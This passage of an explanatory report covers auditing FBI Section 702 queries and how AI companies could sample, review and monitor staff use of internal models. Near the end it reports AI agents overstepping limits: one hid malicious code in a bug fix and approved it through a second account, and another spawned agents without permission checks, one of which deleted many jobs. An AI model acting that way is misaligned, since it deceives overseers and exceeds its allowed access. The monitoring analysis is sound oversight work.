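In the year to April 2025, the department audited about 9,089 queries, or some 175 a week. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI staff searched Section 702 material that year, so each ran four to six of these queries on average. A 5% sample would have missed most of those staff.

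The department kept sampling searches that staff had marked as not concerning US persons. It took one small sample from across the FBI and examined a larger number of searches in selected offices.

| Queries checked | Number checked | Number that broke the rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every query marked as a US-person query, April 2024 to April 2025 | 9,089 | 127 | 1.4% |
| Random sample of other queries from 45 field offices and 7 headquarters units, May and June 2024 | 498 | 4 | 0.8% |
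| Other queries at 18 field offices and one headquarters division, over 60 to 90 days each | 10,667 | 149 | 1.4% |

The compliance rate in the first row is 98.6%, based on 127 breaches in 9,089 queries. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gives 98.66% for the same year, which doesn't match those counts. The 9,089 queries include repeat searches for the same term, whereas the FBI's published yearly totals count each term once, so a ratio of the two would be misleading.

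Of the 127 breaches, 68 failed the legal standard. Most of those were slips, such as a mistyped search term, but in 18 cases the user did not have enough facts to justify the search. Another 49 queries met the standard but lacked a lawyer's approval, and staff ran 23 of them in the first two months after approval became mandatory. These figures rest on the department's own judgements, because the DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not re-examine individual queries. The office cautioned that one good year, after so many bad ones, could not show that the problem was over.

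The figures in the two sampled rows are less certain than those in the first. Four breaches in 498 queries are too few for a precise estimate. The office reviews covered over twenty times as many queries, but these came from only 19 units, and people in the same office tend to make the same mistakes. One user who searched for junk email accounted for 43 of the 149 breaches.

Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the design effect,

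1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the average number of records that reviewers read per unit and ρ, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how closely records from one unit resemble each other. The office reviews covered about 561 queries per unit. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the design effect would be 6.6, and the 10,667 queries would be worth about as much as 1,600 drawn from across the FBI. Office reviews are still the better way to find out why people make mistakes, since reviewers can question the staff involved. A thin sample from every unit is a cheaper way to estimate how common the mistakes are.

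### What a rate for labelled queries can miss

The 98.6% figure covers only the queries that staff marked as US-person queries. If someone searches for an American and marks the search as foreign, the full audit never includes it, and the system doesn't prompt them to get approval or write a reason. The best-known compliance rate therefore leaves out the mistakes that the safeguards are most likely to miss, as well as past uses of the unrecorded filter.

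Mislabelling used to be common. In 2021, the Justice Department found more than 60,000 mislabelled queries, over 90% of them US-person queries that staff had marked as something else. In the samples from 2024 and early 2025, it found 66 such queries, or 0.6% of those it checked. One user with outdated guidance had run 37 of them. Most of the 66 had not received the approval the law requires.

A small share of a large number of queries can change the result considerably. Suppose that in one year FBI staff ran 100,000 queries that they marked as foreign. The table shows how the compliance rate changes if auditors add the mislabelled queries to the 9,089 and count each one as a breach.

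| Share of foreign-marked queries that concern US persons | Mislabelled queries | Compliance rate for all US-person queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.6% |
| 0.26%, the share found without the one user's 37 | 260 | 95.9% |
| 0.6%, the share found | 600 | 92.5% |

The figure of 100,000 is invented. A wrong label does not mean the search itself was improper. Staff ran one group of 30 mislabelled queries to meet their duty to disclose evidence in court cases. All 30 met the legal standard, and a lawyer had approved them. But staff can also use a wrong label to avoid a check. One FBI employee marked a search for a US person as foreign in order to read the results without typing a reason.

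An AI company would have the same problem if it fully reviewed every session that staff marked as "sensitive" and published the result. Reviewers should also sample the unmarked sessions and report how many they had to relabel. Software can help by suggesting a label based on the content of the request, because a session is worth reviewing if the user's label differs from the suggested one.

### When two offices audit the same queries

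The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing has also reviewed every US-person query since the 2024 law. Each query therefore gets one check before it runs and two afterwards. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the two audits largely duplicate each other. It recommended that the Justice Department keep reviewing every query, while the FBI's auditors either take samples or concentrate on matters the department does not cover.

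The department is the better choice for the full review because it is independent of the FBI and has to report violations to the surveillance court, for which it can't rely on someone else's judgement. The FBI's unit for national security audits had only three full-time employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen vacancies. In spring 2025 the FBI moved the office into its Inspection Division and abolished its assistant director's post. The FBI's smaller team could do more good by auditing areas that nobody else reaches.

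The duplication also takes up staff time, because two sets of auditors may ask the same person about the same search. The department's lawyers try to prevent this by reading the FBI auditors' worksheet before they contact anyone, but reading it means the second audit is no longer fully independent of the first.

Two independent audits can be worth paying for because they give an estimate of what both have missed. If one team finds 100 breaches, the other finds 90 and 75 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

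100 × 90 / 75 = 120.

Together the teams have found 115, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, since breaches that one team finds hard to spot are usually hard for the other too. The FBI's two audits can't provide even this estimate. The inspector general judged a comparison impractical because each team's assessments can influence the other's and the audits have different aims. For example, the FBI's auditors also check whether staff followed an internal rule to file the approval form on time. An organisation could get most of the benefit by having two teams review the same small random sample without sharing notes, and dividing the rest of the work between them.

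Full review of one class of queries can also draw reviewers away from the rota. The department moved auditors to the full review and planned to visit four large offices (Washington, New York, Chicago and Los Angeles) every other year and the rest every three or four years. With 56 offices, that means 15 to 19 visits a year, which is below its usual range. The visits are one of the few ways to find mislabelled queries, so making them less often would make it harder to check whether the full review covers every query it should. The department later said that it might change this plan, depending on staff and other demands.

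The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years. It required the full audit only until 20 April 2026, or sooner if the attorney general certified that the FBI had a suitable audit of its own. Under the law's terms, renewing Section 702 does not by itself extend the audit duty, so Congress would have to extend that as well. The department could still choose to continue the audit, as the inspector general advised.

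### A schedule set by law for accounting firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates company auditors in the US, has less freedom to delay its inspections. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires it to inspect accounting firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if they audit 100 or fewer. Inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits.

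The Justice Department's plan also gave large units more frequent visits, but the department could revise it by itself. A maximum gap between visits, set in law or in a rule that the audit team can't change, protects small units when reviewers are busy. It also makes a missed visit obvious, because anyone can compare the dates with the rule.

An AI company should decide how often to review a unit by what its members can do with their access, rather than by the unit's size. Size is a reasonable guide for accounting firms, since more investors depend on the large ones, but at an AI company five people with a helpful-only model may be able to do more harm than 500 people in sales. If 10 of the company's 56 units have dangerous access, reviewing those every year and the other 46 every three years takes about 25 visits a year. Reviewers with capacity for 28 could use the rest for surprise return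 visits.

### Rules for teams that keep changing

An AI company can't copy a schedule that counts in years, because many of its teams won't last that long. If a team exists for six months and reviewers come every two years, the team has only a 25% chance of being reviewed. Reorganisations also rename units, and a careless scheduler may treat a renamed unit as one that has never been due for a review.

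Suppose the company has 60 teams, reviews 20 of them each quarter and allows no team to miss more than three quarters running. By the same calculation as before, about 11 of the 20 reviews would be compulsory. The other nine would go by lot to the remaining teams, and a team reviewed last quarter would have a 19% chance of another review this quarter. The company would need some further rules to keep this working as teams change:

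- Review a new team within two months of its first access to a restricted model. The FBI's missing approvals were most frequent just after the rule changed, and people in new teams are also likely to be unsure of the rules.
- When teams merge, give the new team the earlier of their last review dates. If one had its review in March and the other has waited since the previous June, the merged team has waited since June. When a team splits, each part keeps the old date.
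- When a team closes, keep its log and leave its name in the draw until reviewers have read a sample. Otherwise a manager could avoid a review by dissolving the team.
- Check a team's records within weeks of a change of tool or a move to a less restricted model. This extra check should not restart the clock for the full review, because it may cover only the new tool.
- Assign every record to the unit that the log shows at the time of the request. Contractors, executives and people between teams need a unit of their own. The records in all the units should add up to the total in the log, and any difference means that the rota has left someone out.
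- Draw the teams shortly before each round, and let reviewers read back to the previous review. They should also take a small random sample from all the teams every month, so that no team is ever free of review.
- If reviewers have to postpone a visit, keep the team's clock running and put it first in the next round.

To apply these rules, the scheduler must know which teams exist. The official organisation chart may be months out of date, so she should also check who has access to each model and which cost centres pay for its use. A team that appears in those records but not on the rota should go into the next round without waiting for the draw.

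With every compliance rate, the company should report how many teams are overdue for review and the longest time any team has currently been waiting. A 99% rate from 20 teams is much less reassuring if another 15 have gone over a year without a review, particularly if those 15 include the people with the fewest restrictions on what they can ask a model.

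## Judging the sampled records and acting on them

After drawing a sample, reviewers have to decide which records show that someone broke the rules, why, and what should happen to the people involved. Without a shared method, reviewers may reach different answers about the same record, and the organisation's measured breach rate will then depend partly on who reviewed the records.

### Reviewing a single record

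Suppose a reviewer at an AI company draws a record in which an engineer on the billing team asked an internal model for code that exploits a flaw in a payment server. Her purpose record reads "Helping the test team, ticket 5120". The reviewer first compares the request with that purpose and with the engineer's access level.

A checklist makes this step more consistent. The FBI's internal auditors consider the same nine points for every US-person query, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Several points concern approval, such as whether the approver had the authority to give it and whether the search terms match the approved ones. Another covers the legal standard, which requires a search to have a permitted purpose, be reasonably tailored to it, and rest on specific facts. An AI company could build its checklist from the four tests of a purpose record and its own rules on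 who may use each model.

The reviewer then looks for supporting records that the engineer did not make. Here, a tester opened ticket 5120, which names the same flaw, two days before the request. The reviewer should also check who controls the accounts behind such records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent that hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to approve the change. A reviewer who checked only for an approval would have found nothing wrong.

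If the records leave doubt about a query, the reviewer asks the user. FBI auditors do this by email, copying in a lawyer, and record the answer. They try to finish within a week of receiving the data. An open question such as "What was this request for?" works better than "Was this for ticket 5120?", which suggests an answer. If the record suggests theft, the reviewer should go to the security team before contacting the user, because a guilty user could destroy evidence.

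The engineer replies that the tester wanted her help because she knew the payment server, and that she didn't know the rules allowed only testers to use the model this way. The tester confirms her account. The reviewer can now put the record into one of four classes.

| Result | What the reviewer has established | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | The use followed the rules | A tester wrote the exploit for an approved test | Close the case |
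| Mistaken | The use broke a rule, but the user did not mean to | The billing engineer helped without the right access | Explain the rule, and check whether others make the same mistake |
| Deliberate | The user knew the rule and broke it | An engineer invented a ticket to get the code | Open a disciplinary investigation |
| Unresolved | The evidence does not settle the question | The ticket is missing and the user has left the company | Record what is missing, and report the case separately |

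Without a class for unresolved records, busy reviewers may count doubtful records as proper. In a sample of 400 with six improper records and eight unresolved ones, the improper share is 1.5% if all eight were proper and 3.5% if none were.

Some findings show that the rule needs to change. FBI staff broke the rules when they searched for junk email to mark it as irrelevant, because the searches had no intelligence purpose. The surveillance court has since approved an exception for such searches. Past decisions can help reviewers treat similar cases alike. Since June 2025, the Justice Department has given the FBI's auditors copies of its notices reporting violations to the court, and the auditors consult them as precedents.

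### Second opinions

A second reviewer can check the first reviewer's judgement, as long as she doesn't know what he decided. If she receives only records that he called improper, she can guess his verdict, so the organisation should mix in some that he passed.

Suppose the first reviewer finds six improper records in 400. The second reviewer gets those six and a random 74 of the other 394, shuffled together. She agrees that four of the six are improper and finds one improper record among the 74. The two reviewers agree on 77 of 80 records, or 96%, but the rate is high largely because most records are plainly proper. Of the seven records that either reviewer called improper, they agree on only four.

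A third person then settles the three disagreements. If he sides with the second reviewer each time, four of the original findings stand and one new finding is added. The new finding represents about five records, because the second reviewer read fewer than a fifth of the records that the first had passed. The estimate for the sample rises from 1.5% to about 2.3%, although a correction based on one record is very uncertain. The organisation should also find out why the reviewers disagreed, since an unclear rule may explain more of the disagreement than carelessness does.

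### Managers or a central team

The billing engineer's manager could probably judge her request in minutes, because he knows whether his team agreed to help the testers. A central reviewer would take longer and might misread the technical work. However, the manager may have ordered the work himself, or may want to protect a valued colleague.

Since 2023, the FBI has held field office leaders accountable for surveillance compliance in the annual reviews that affect their bonuses and promotions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. This gives them a reason to train their staff, but also to keep violations quiet. The inspector general could not determine whether the measure had improved compliance.

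Self-reporting found few violations. In the year to April 2025, three FBI field offices reported a total of four improper US-person queries, while the Justice Department's full audit found 127. The gap doesn't prove that the offices hid anything, because they knew that auditors would read every query anyway.

FBI assessments provide similar evidence. These are inquiries that agents can open without the legal grounds needed for a criminal investigation, and the FBI opened about 127,000 from 2018 to 2024. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, concludes that the FBI undercounts breaches of its assessment policy because it relies on self-reporting and infrequent audits. The undercounting matters because some assessments had sensitive subjects. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using ‘assessment’ authority* (2026)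 reports that agents examined more than 1,000 journalists, religious organisations, politicians and others.

At US securities firms, supervisors do this work under Rule 3110 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. The rule requires a registered principal, a supervisor with a special qualification, to review correspondence and internal messages about the firm's securities business. The principal can delegate the reading but remains responsible for it. Firms can concentrate on the riskiest messages, but they have to record who reviewed which message, when, and what they did about any serious problem. Just opening a message does not count as reviewing it.

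The rule also generally bars supervisors from reviewing their own activities or those of people who decide their pay. A supervisor may still have a conflict of interest if he benefits when the people he reviews bring in more business.

An AI company could combine the two approaches by having the manager supply the facts in writing and the central team then decide each case. The team would still need enough expertise to question the manager. Justice Department lawyers thought the FBI's auditors did not yet know the law well enough to decide by themselves which violations to report to the court, and some witnesses suggested giving the auditors their own lawyers. An AI company's reviewers could similarly borrow a tester from a unit that does not answer to the same manager.

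### Using a monitor to choose cases

Reviewers can't give this much attention to every record, so many organisations use software to pick out suspicious ones. Suppose staff send 1,000,000 prompts in a quarter and 20 of them are improper. The software catches 90% of the improper prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the proper ones. It flags 18 improper prompts and about 1,000 proper ones, so fewer than one in 50 of the flagged prompts is improper.

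Catching every improper prompt would add only two true alarms. If the monitor flagged only 0.01% of proper prompts, false alarms would fall to about 100 and 15% of all alarms would be correct. When misuse is rare, the amount of time reviewers waste depends mostly on the false-alarm rate.

A second filter can have a similar effect. In the table, it is assumed to keep 90% of the true alarms and remove 95% of the false ones.

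| Stage | Improper prompts | Proper prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 20 | 999,980 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 18 | About 1,000 |
| Kept by the second filter | About 16 | About 50 |

If people have time to read 66 cases, they will find about 16 improper prompts by reading cases that the filter kept, but only about one by drawing cases at random from everything the monitor flagged.

People also need to sample the prompts that the monitor did not flag, because the 18 true alarms would look the same whether it had missed two improper prompts or 2,000. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged prompts would contain about six improper ones if the monitor had missed 2,000, and almost certainly none if it had missed two. Finding none would therefore rule out a failure on the larger scale, but as many as 1,000 improper prompts could still be in the log.

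The company can also measure the catch rate more precisely by planting realistic improper prompts and counting how many the monitor flags. Reviewers need a separate sample of the prompts that the filter discards. There are only about 950 of these, so reviewers could occasionally read them all.

### How Anthropic passes cases to people

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic used model-written summaries and read about 20 full transcripts a week, out of about 10,000 flagged cases. By August, researchers were reading about 50 sessions a week. If one flagged case in 100 were serious and the February researcher had picked her 20 transcripts at random, she would have seen one serious case every five weeks on average. The summaries probably helped her choose better, but Anthropic has not published how much.

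Anthropic also says that when someone notices strange behaviour by a model, staff weigh several factors in deciding how much effort to spend investigating it. They may set up a task force for a major problem, but are less likely to pursue a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. The company had not tested how well these investigations catch misaligned models, and it acknowledged that they might not reliably catch subtle cases.

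These priorities make sense for improving a model, since a common fault will affect many future sessions. An audit of staff needs different priorities, because an employee who steals something once may leave only one odd record. Anthropic's security team handles malicious insiders separately and can trace an alert to its source. The company has not said how many alerts about employees reach that team or how many its staff investigate.

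Another Anthropic tool comes closer to judging a purpose record. When someone proposes a change to shared code, a Claude model checks whether the stated purpose matches what the change does. A company could ask a model to make the same comparison for a sample of staff queries and show people the mismatches. It would have to treat the model's answer only as a reason to look further, since a vague purpose may match any query.

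### Turning findings into an estimate

If six records in a random sample of 400 are improper, the estimated improper share of the log is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 3.2%. The lower limit is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding six or more improper records in the sample, and the upper limit is the rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding six or fewer. For a log of 200,000 records, the estimate is 3,000 improper records, with a plausible range of about 1,200 to 6,400.

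This interval covers only sampling error and is calculated as if reviewers had judged all 400 records correctly. If they recognise only 45 of 60 planted improper records, or 75%, the estimate rises to 2% and the interval to about 0.7% to 4.3%. Even that range is too narrow, because a test with 60 records measures the reviewers' skill only roughly.

The estimate also depends on what the organisation counts as one breach. When FBI staff run a batch of 50 searches for one stated reason and two fail the legal standard, reviewers count all 50 as improper, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That rule counts every search that rested on a faulty decision, but it makes one bad decision look like 50. An AI company whose agents make hundreds of requests should report both the number of improper requests and the number of human decisions behind them.

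### What to tell a board or regulator

A board member who learns only that 98.5% of sampled records were proper can't judge how much to rely on the figure. The audit team should report at least:

- the estimated total use of each system, and the share that the log covers;
- the number of records that reviewers drew from each stratum, and the sampling rate;
- the number of proper, mistaken, deliberate and unresolved cases;
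- the estimated breach rate, with its interval and the rule for counting breaches;
- the share of planted cases that reviewers recognised, and how often second reviewers disagreed with the first;
- the number of alerts, how many people read, and how many they confirmed, separately from the random sample;
- the number of open investigations, how long the oldest has been open, and what penalties followed the closed ones;
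- the units whose reviews are overdue.

US law requires the FBI to report some of these figures to Congress each year, including its ongoing personnel investigations, the outcomes of completed ones and any resulting penalties. If a company publishes similar figures, it should combine small groups, because colleagues could easily identify the one offender in a team of four.

People can disagree about what even good figures mean. The Justice Department cites a compliance rate of about 98% in 2023 as evidence that its reforms were working. Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* looks at the year after the 2024 law and argues that the FBI's conduct strengthens the case for requiring warrants. It cites the FBI's failure to track some searches, along with other violations. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about whether the rules allow too much. A compliance rate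 can't settle the second question because it only measures how often staff follow the rules.

Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that legal duties to report serious AI incidents begin only when a company knows about one. A company that searches its logs thoroughly may therefore have more to report than a careless competitor. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage by requiring every company to report its coverage and sampling rates, whether or not it finds anything.

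### Graded penalties

The FBI announced its accountability procedures in June 2023, after members of Congress asked what happened to staff who broke the search rules. The FBI refers suspected deliberate or reckless breaches, such as searching for a romantic interest, to its Inspection Division, and the employee immediately loses access to the surveillance data. FBI lawyers investigate other breaches to decide whether the employee was negligent. The employee can explain the search and provide more information. An assistant director makes the final decision after consulting a senior lawyer and a compliance adviser.

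The penalty for negligence depends on how many negligent breaches the employee has had within 24 months.

| Negligent breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| First | The employee loses access until he repeats all the mandatory training and has individual training with a lawyer |
| Second | The same, and he must also attend a Justice Department review and have a lawyer approve all his searches for between two weeks and a year |
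| Third | He loses access while an assistant director decides whether he may have it back and whether to refer him for possible recklessness |

Since 2024 the procedures have also covered people who approve improper searches. In one case, a user correctly wrote on the approval form that seven searches concerned the news media and needed the deputy director's permission. The lawyer who reviewed the form approved the searches without reminding the user to get that permission, and the user ran them. If the FBI had looked only at the user's conduct, it would have missed the lawyer's part in the mistake.

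From June 2023 to November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in only six. Many of the others involved slips such as mistyped search terms. Five of the six employees had not applied the legal standard thoughtfully, for instance by running searches their training had specifically warned against. All six lost access and had to retrain, and FBI witnesses said nobody had committed a second negligent breach. The FBI referred one other employee to the Inspection Division to establish whether that person had deliberately avoided seeking approval for searches about journalists.

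The small number of negligence findings is hard to interpret. Most of the errors may have been innocent, but the FBI was also judging its own staff, and the inspector general did not decide the cases again. At first, some employees waited several months for a decision. The FBI then created a faster route for people with no more than three improper searches, all caused by typing errors.

An organisation that reviews only a small sample can't use this scale unchanged. Suppose an employee makes 10 negligent queries in two years and reviewers sample 5% of the log. They have a 40% chance of finding at least one, but only about a 1% chance of finding three, so the third penalty would almost never apply. After finding a first negligent breach, reviewers should therefore read more of that employee's records before deciding whether it was isolated, and report the results as a triggered review.

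### Whether penalties deter people

The inspector general thought the FBI's penalties probably improved compliance but could not say by how much, because other reforms began around the same time. To isolate the effect of one measure, researchers need a comparison group that did not receive it.

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre. It covered 444 employees whom monitoring software had identified opening patients' records without authorisation. Of these, 219 received an email warning and 225 did not. Four of the warned employees (about 2%) opened records without authorisation again, compared with 90 (40%) of those not warned.

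The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and an email costs almost nothing. However, the researchers classed the trial as nonrandomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways. It took place at only one hospital. It counted only the repeat offences that the software detected, so some employees may have learned to avoid detection instead of stopping. The trial also included only people who had already broken the rules, so it didn't measure whether the emails deterred anyone else.

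The result still supports sending a message promptly after a minor first breach, before any formal process begins. An AI company could use the message to quote the rule, explain why the request broke it and invite the employee to correct the record. This would be a poor response to suspected theft, because a thief would learn which query had raised suspicion.

### Privacy and confidential work

Staff who use an AI system at work may write about an illness or a dispute with a manager, or ask for help with a complaint to a regulator. A reviewer who reads these records can harm the employee even if she finds no breach. The organisation should bar reviewers from passing private details to managers or using the sample to judge how well someone works. If an employee is preparing a complaint about the company, the reviewer should not tell the people the complaint is about.

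Employment law may also limit the audit. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employee had lost his job after his employer read his messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights said courts should consider whether the employer gave notice of the monitoring, how intrusive it was and whether a milder method would have worked. New York State requires private employers to notify new staff in writing if they monitor electronic communications. A company with staff in several countries may therefore have to give different notices and withhold some records from reviewers in other countries.

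When a team does confidential research, such as studying how to make a dangerous virus harder to build, each additional person who reads its records makes a leak more likely. The company can train and clear a reviewer from a different unit, let her read the records only on the team's isolated machines, and let her take away only her classifications, not the text. This slows her down, but excluding the project would leave some of the most dangerous queries unreviewed.

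### When staff stop making proper queries

Audits and penalties can also discourage legitimate work. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board gives these totals for the FBI's US-person search terms in years that end in November:

| Year | Search terms |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general they worried that agents were not running searches that could reveal threats. Some blamed the paperwork, and others blamed "audit fatigue", the burden of answering repeated questions from several sets of auditors. Witnesses also said colleagues feared punishment for honest mistakes and called the consequences "FISA jail", after the surveillance law. None of the employees the inspector general interviewed said they were personally reluctant to search.

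No one has systematically studied why the number fell. The surveillance court saw the decline as a sign that the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy, and some of the searches that staff stopped running may have been unnecessary. Staff have not avoided all the searches that attract the most scrutiny. Searches about politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, and searches in batch jobs rose from 673 to 3,486. The FBI suggested that operational need and greater familiarity with the rules might explain the increases, but it had not formally studied either one.

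To find missing queries, an organisation could take a random sample of investigations and ask an experienced analyst who has not seen the search log which searches she would have run. If the investigators left out many of them, the reviewers could ask why. Similarly, an AI company could compare its safety test plan with the tests that staff ran.

Staff may also be less afraid of mistakes if they can practise. Almost every witness the inspector general interviewed liked the idea of a training system in which a bad search would not count as a violation. The FBI was developing a tool that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and explains the rating. Some witnesses feared the tool would itself discourage searches, because a user might abandon a proper search after a "high" rating instead of improving the written reason for it.

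Reluctant staff may also get the same information another way. The Justice Department has heard anecdotes of FBI employees reading through surveillance data by hand to avoid running a search. Reading by hand is slow and could expose them to more private messages than a narrow query would. At an AI company, an employee who fears the audit could move her work to a personal account with another provider, where her employer would have no log to sample.

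## Testing whether the least supervised users are checked least

An organisation's sampling rate counts only logged records, so it stays the same if an employee moves her work to an account outside the log. A single rate for the whole organisation also doesn't show whose records the reviewers read. That matters most for less-supervised users, whose work few others see or can question, such as contractors, night-shift technicians and members of isolated research teams. An engineer on a shared project has colleagues who may notice an odd request, but the audit may be the only check on someone who works alone, so a low review rate does more damage there.

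An organisation can use records it mostly already has to test whether its least supervised users are checked least. It ranks users by how much of their work others see, divides the ranking into groups, and compares the number of reviews in each group.

### Ranking users by supervision

The list of users should come from each system's access records, because a staff directory often leaves out contractors, temporary testers and the owners of automated agents. These people are among the most important to include in the test.

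For each user, the organisation can draw 20 recent pieces of work at random, such as code changes, test reports or analyses, and count how many another person read within a week. Someone with 16 out of 20 scores 80%. An approval should count only if the approver opened the work, because a manager who approves 60 changes in an hour has read very few. Work that nobody else knows about won't appear in shared files or tickets, so the organisation should also sample work from computing records and ask users what they did in a few randomly chosen weeks.

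Scoring people by hand is too slow for an organisation with thousands of staff. It could score a few hundred this way and use those scores to test a quicker measure for everyone else, such as the share of a person's code changes that a colleague reviewed or the share of shifts worked with a teammate present.

Job titles are a poor substitute for either measure, because two colleagues may read everything a senior engineer writes while a junior technician works alone from midnight to eight. The score should also leave out the audit. If users got points for having their queries reviewed, the least supervised group would have the fewest reviews by definition. For the same reason, the organisation should settle who is in each group before anyone looks at the review counts.

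### Counting the reviews

Suppose a company compares its most and least supervised groups over one quarter, using its internal bills to see how many requests are missing from the log.

| | Most supervised | Least supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 | 40 |
| Logged queries | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Unlogged queries | 100 | 6,000 |
| Queries reviewed | 400 | 2 |
| Reviews per user | 1 | 0.05 |
| Reviews per 1,000 logged queries | 10 | 1 |
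| Reviews per 1,000 queries, logged or not | About 10 | 0.25 |

Reviewers read 1% of the logged queries from the most supervised group and 0.1% from the least supervised, a tenfold gap. The gap per user is twentyfold, because people in the least supervised group also make half as many logged queries each. At least 38 of the 40 people in that group had no query reviewed all quarter. The company should count unlogged queries as unreviewed, which widens the gap per query to about fortyfold.

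The company should calculate all three rates because they point to different remedies. A gap in the rate per logged query means reviewers are choosing too few of the group's records. If only the rate per user is low, the sample probably favours heavy users, and reviewing a minimum number of records per person would help. If the gap appears only after the company adds unlogged use, it has to repair the log before more sampling can help.

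The quarter's rate of 0.1% is based on only two reviews, so chance could have made it higher or lower than the rate the company's procedures would produce over many quarters. The 95% interval for that longer-term rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.36%, so the true gap per logged query could be from about threefold to eightyfold. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, since a 1% sample of 2,000 queries would contain 20 on average and almost never two or fewer.

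With a smaller group, the company might not be able to tell whether reviewers are checking it less. If the least supervised people had made only 200 logged queries, a fair 1% sample would still include none of those queries about 13% of the time. The company could combine several quarters before drawing a conclusion. It should also check whether the reviews came in batches, because 20 records from one person's session are weak evidence of how often reviewers reach the other 39 people.

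The company should count random and triggered reviews separately. Complaints usually come from people who saw something, so a well-supervised user may have more triggered reviews because more colleagues can report her. A monitor that runs only on the tools most staff use can also lead to more triggered reviews of well-supervised users. The company should also count automated reading separately from human review, since software could read all of a group's records without a person ever reading one.

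### How the overall rate hides the gap

The company in the example could truthfully tell its board that reviewers read 402 of 42,000 logged queries, or 0.96%. If they had read none from the least supervised group, the figure would still have been 0.95%, because that group makes so few of the logged queries. The company could double the overall rate by reading another 400 queries from the people it already checks most.

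Raising the least supervised group's review rate to 1% would take 18 more reviews, or 36 minutes at two minutes each. Reviewers still could not check the 6,000 unlogged queries, so the company should report the rate both with and without them.

Differences in access can also hide a gap, for example if reviewers in another quarter read a larger share of queries to a restricted model that the least supervised people use more often.

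| Model | Group | Queries | Reviewed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most supervised | 39,000 | 390 | 1% |
| Ordinary | Least supervised | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Restricted | Most supervised | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Restricted | Least supervised | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Both | Most supervised | 40,000 | 490 | 1.2% |
| Both | Least supervised | 2,000 | 21 | 1.1% |

On the ordinary model, the least supervised people get a tenth of the checks that others get, and on the restricted model they get a fifth. This difference almost disappears in the totals, so the company has to compare people who use the same model, and preferably people doing similar work.

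Equal review rates would still leave the groups unequally checked, because the audit is only one way others see someone's work. Suppose colleagues see 80% of the work in one group and 5% in the other, and reviewers draw records independently of what colleagues see. With review rates of 1% and 0.1%, someone other than the user sees about 80.2% of the first group's work and 5.1% of the second's. Reviewers would have to read about 79% of the second group's queries to close that gap by sampling alone. The calculation overstates the difference, because a colleague's glance is a weaker check than a proper review. It still suggests that an organisation should also consider having people work in pairs, particularly where they use dangerous models.

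### How uneven coverage arises

These users can be left out of the audit without anyone intending it. Teams often start using a tool before it is connected to the log, and research teams tend to adopt tools early. Suppose the connection takes three months for every team. A team that switches to a new tool every six months will have half its use unlogged, while a sales team that keeps the same tool for three years will have about 8% unlogged.

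Prohibiting a tool can make this worse. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton (2026), warns other security leaders that refusing requests to use AI agents leads to "shadow adoption", which produces no monitoring data. Anthropic sells such agents and published the piece on its website, so he has a commercial reason to favour approval. The warning is still plausible, because staff who need a tool for their work may find another way to get it. The unlogged column in the coverage test could therefore grow after a company tightens its rules.

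In February, a small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of its coding supervisor, some with good reason, because they handled customer data. But exemptions also build up. If a company grants ten a quarter and ends only two, it will have 96 after three years, and some of the original reasons will no longer apply. If every exemption had an end date, someone would have to reconsider it. The company should also record what replaces the missing check, such as review by a cleared colleague.

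A small team's queries can go unread even when the same sampling rules apply to everyone. If five people make 100 queries in total and reviewers sample 0.2% of queries, there is an 82% chance that none of the team's queries are picked. Small units may also be visited rarely. The Justice Department, for example, reached some small FBI offices only every four years. Small teams also have fewer people to notice that nobody has checked them.

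Two organisations could check contractors, and each may leave it to the other. The vendor hires them and knows their work history, but the client runs the model and holds the log. If the vendor vets them only for ordinary office work and the client's auditors sample only employees' queries, nobody examines what contractors ask the model. A contract can prevent this by naming who keeps the log, who reviews it and who may question the user.

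Reviewers also tend to begin with records that are easy to read. A chat in a standard format takes less work to review than a week of agent activity spread over several files. In August, Anthropic monitored the most common agent software most heavily, which is a sensible way to cover a lot of use quickly. A small team with its own tools could wait much longer for similar coverage. How well that team is supervised depends on how it works, so the organisation has to measure supervision separately.

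### Gaps that Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has described several gaps in its own checks in enough detail to show who they missed. In one case, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the blog post about the company's document, the agent started other agents without the usual permission checks because of outdated instructions. One of those agents deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how the company discovered the problem.

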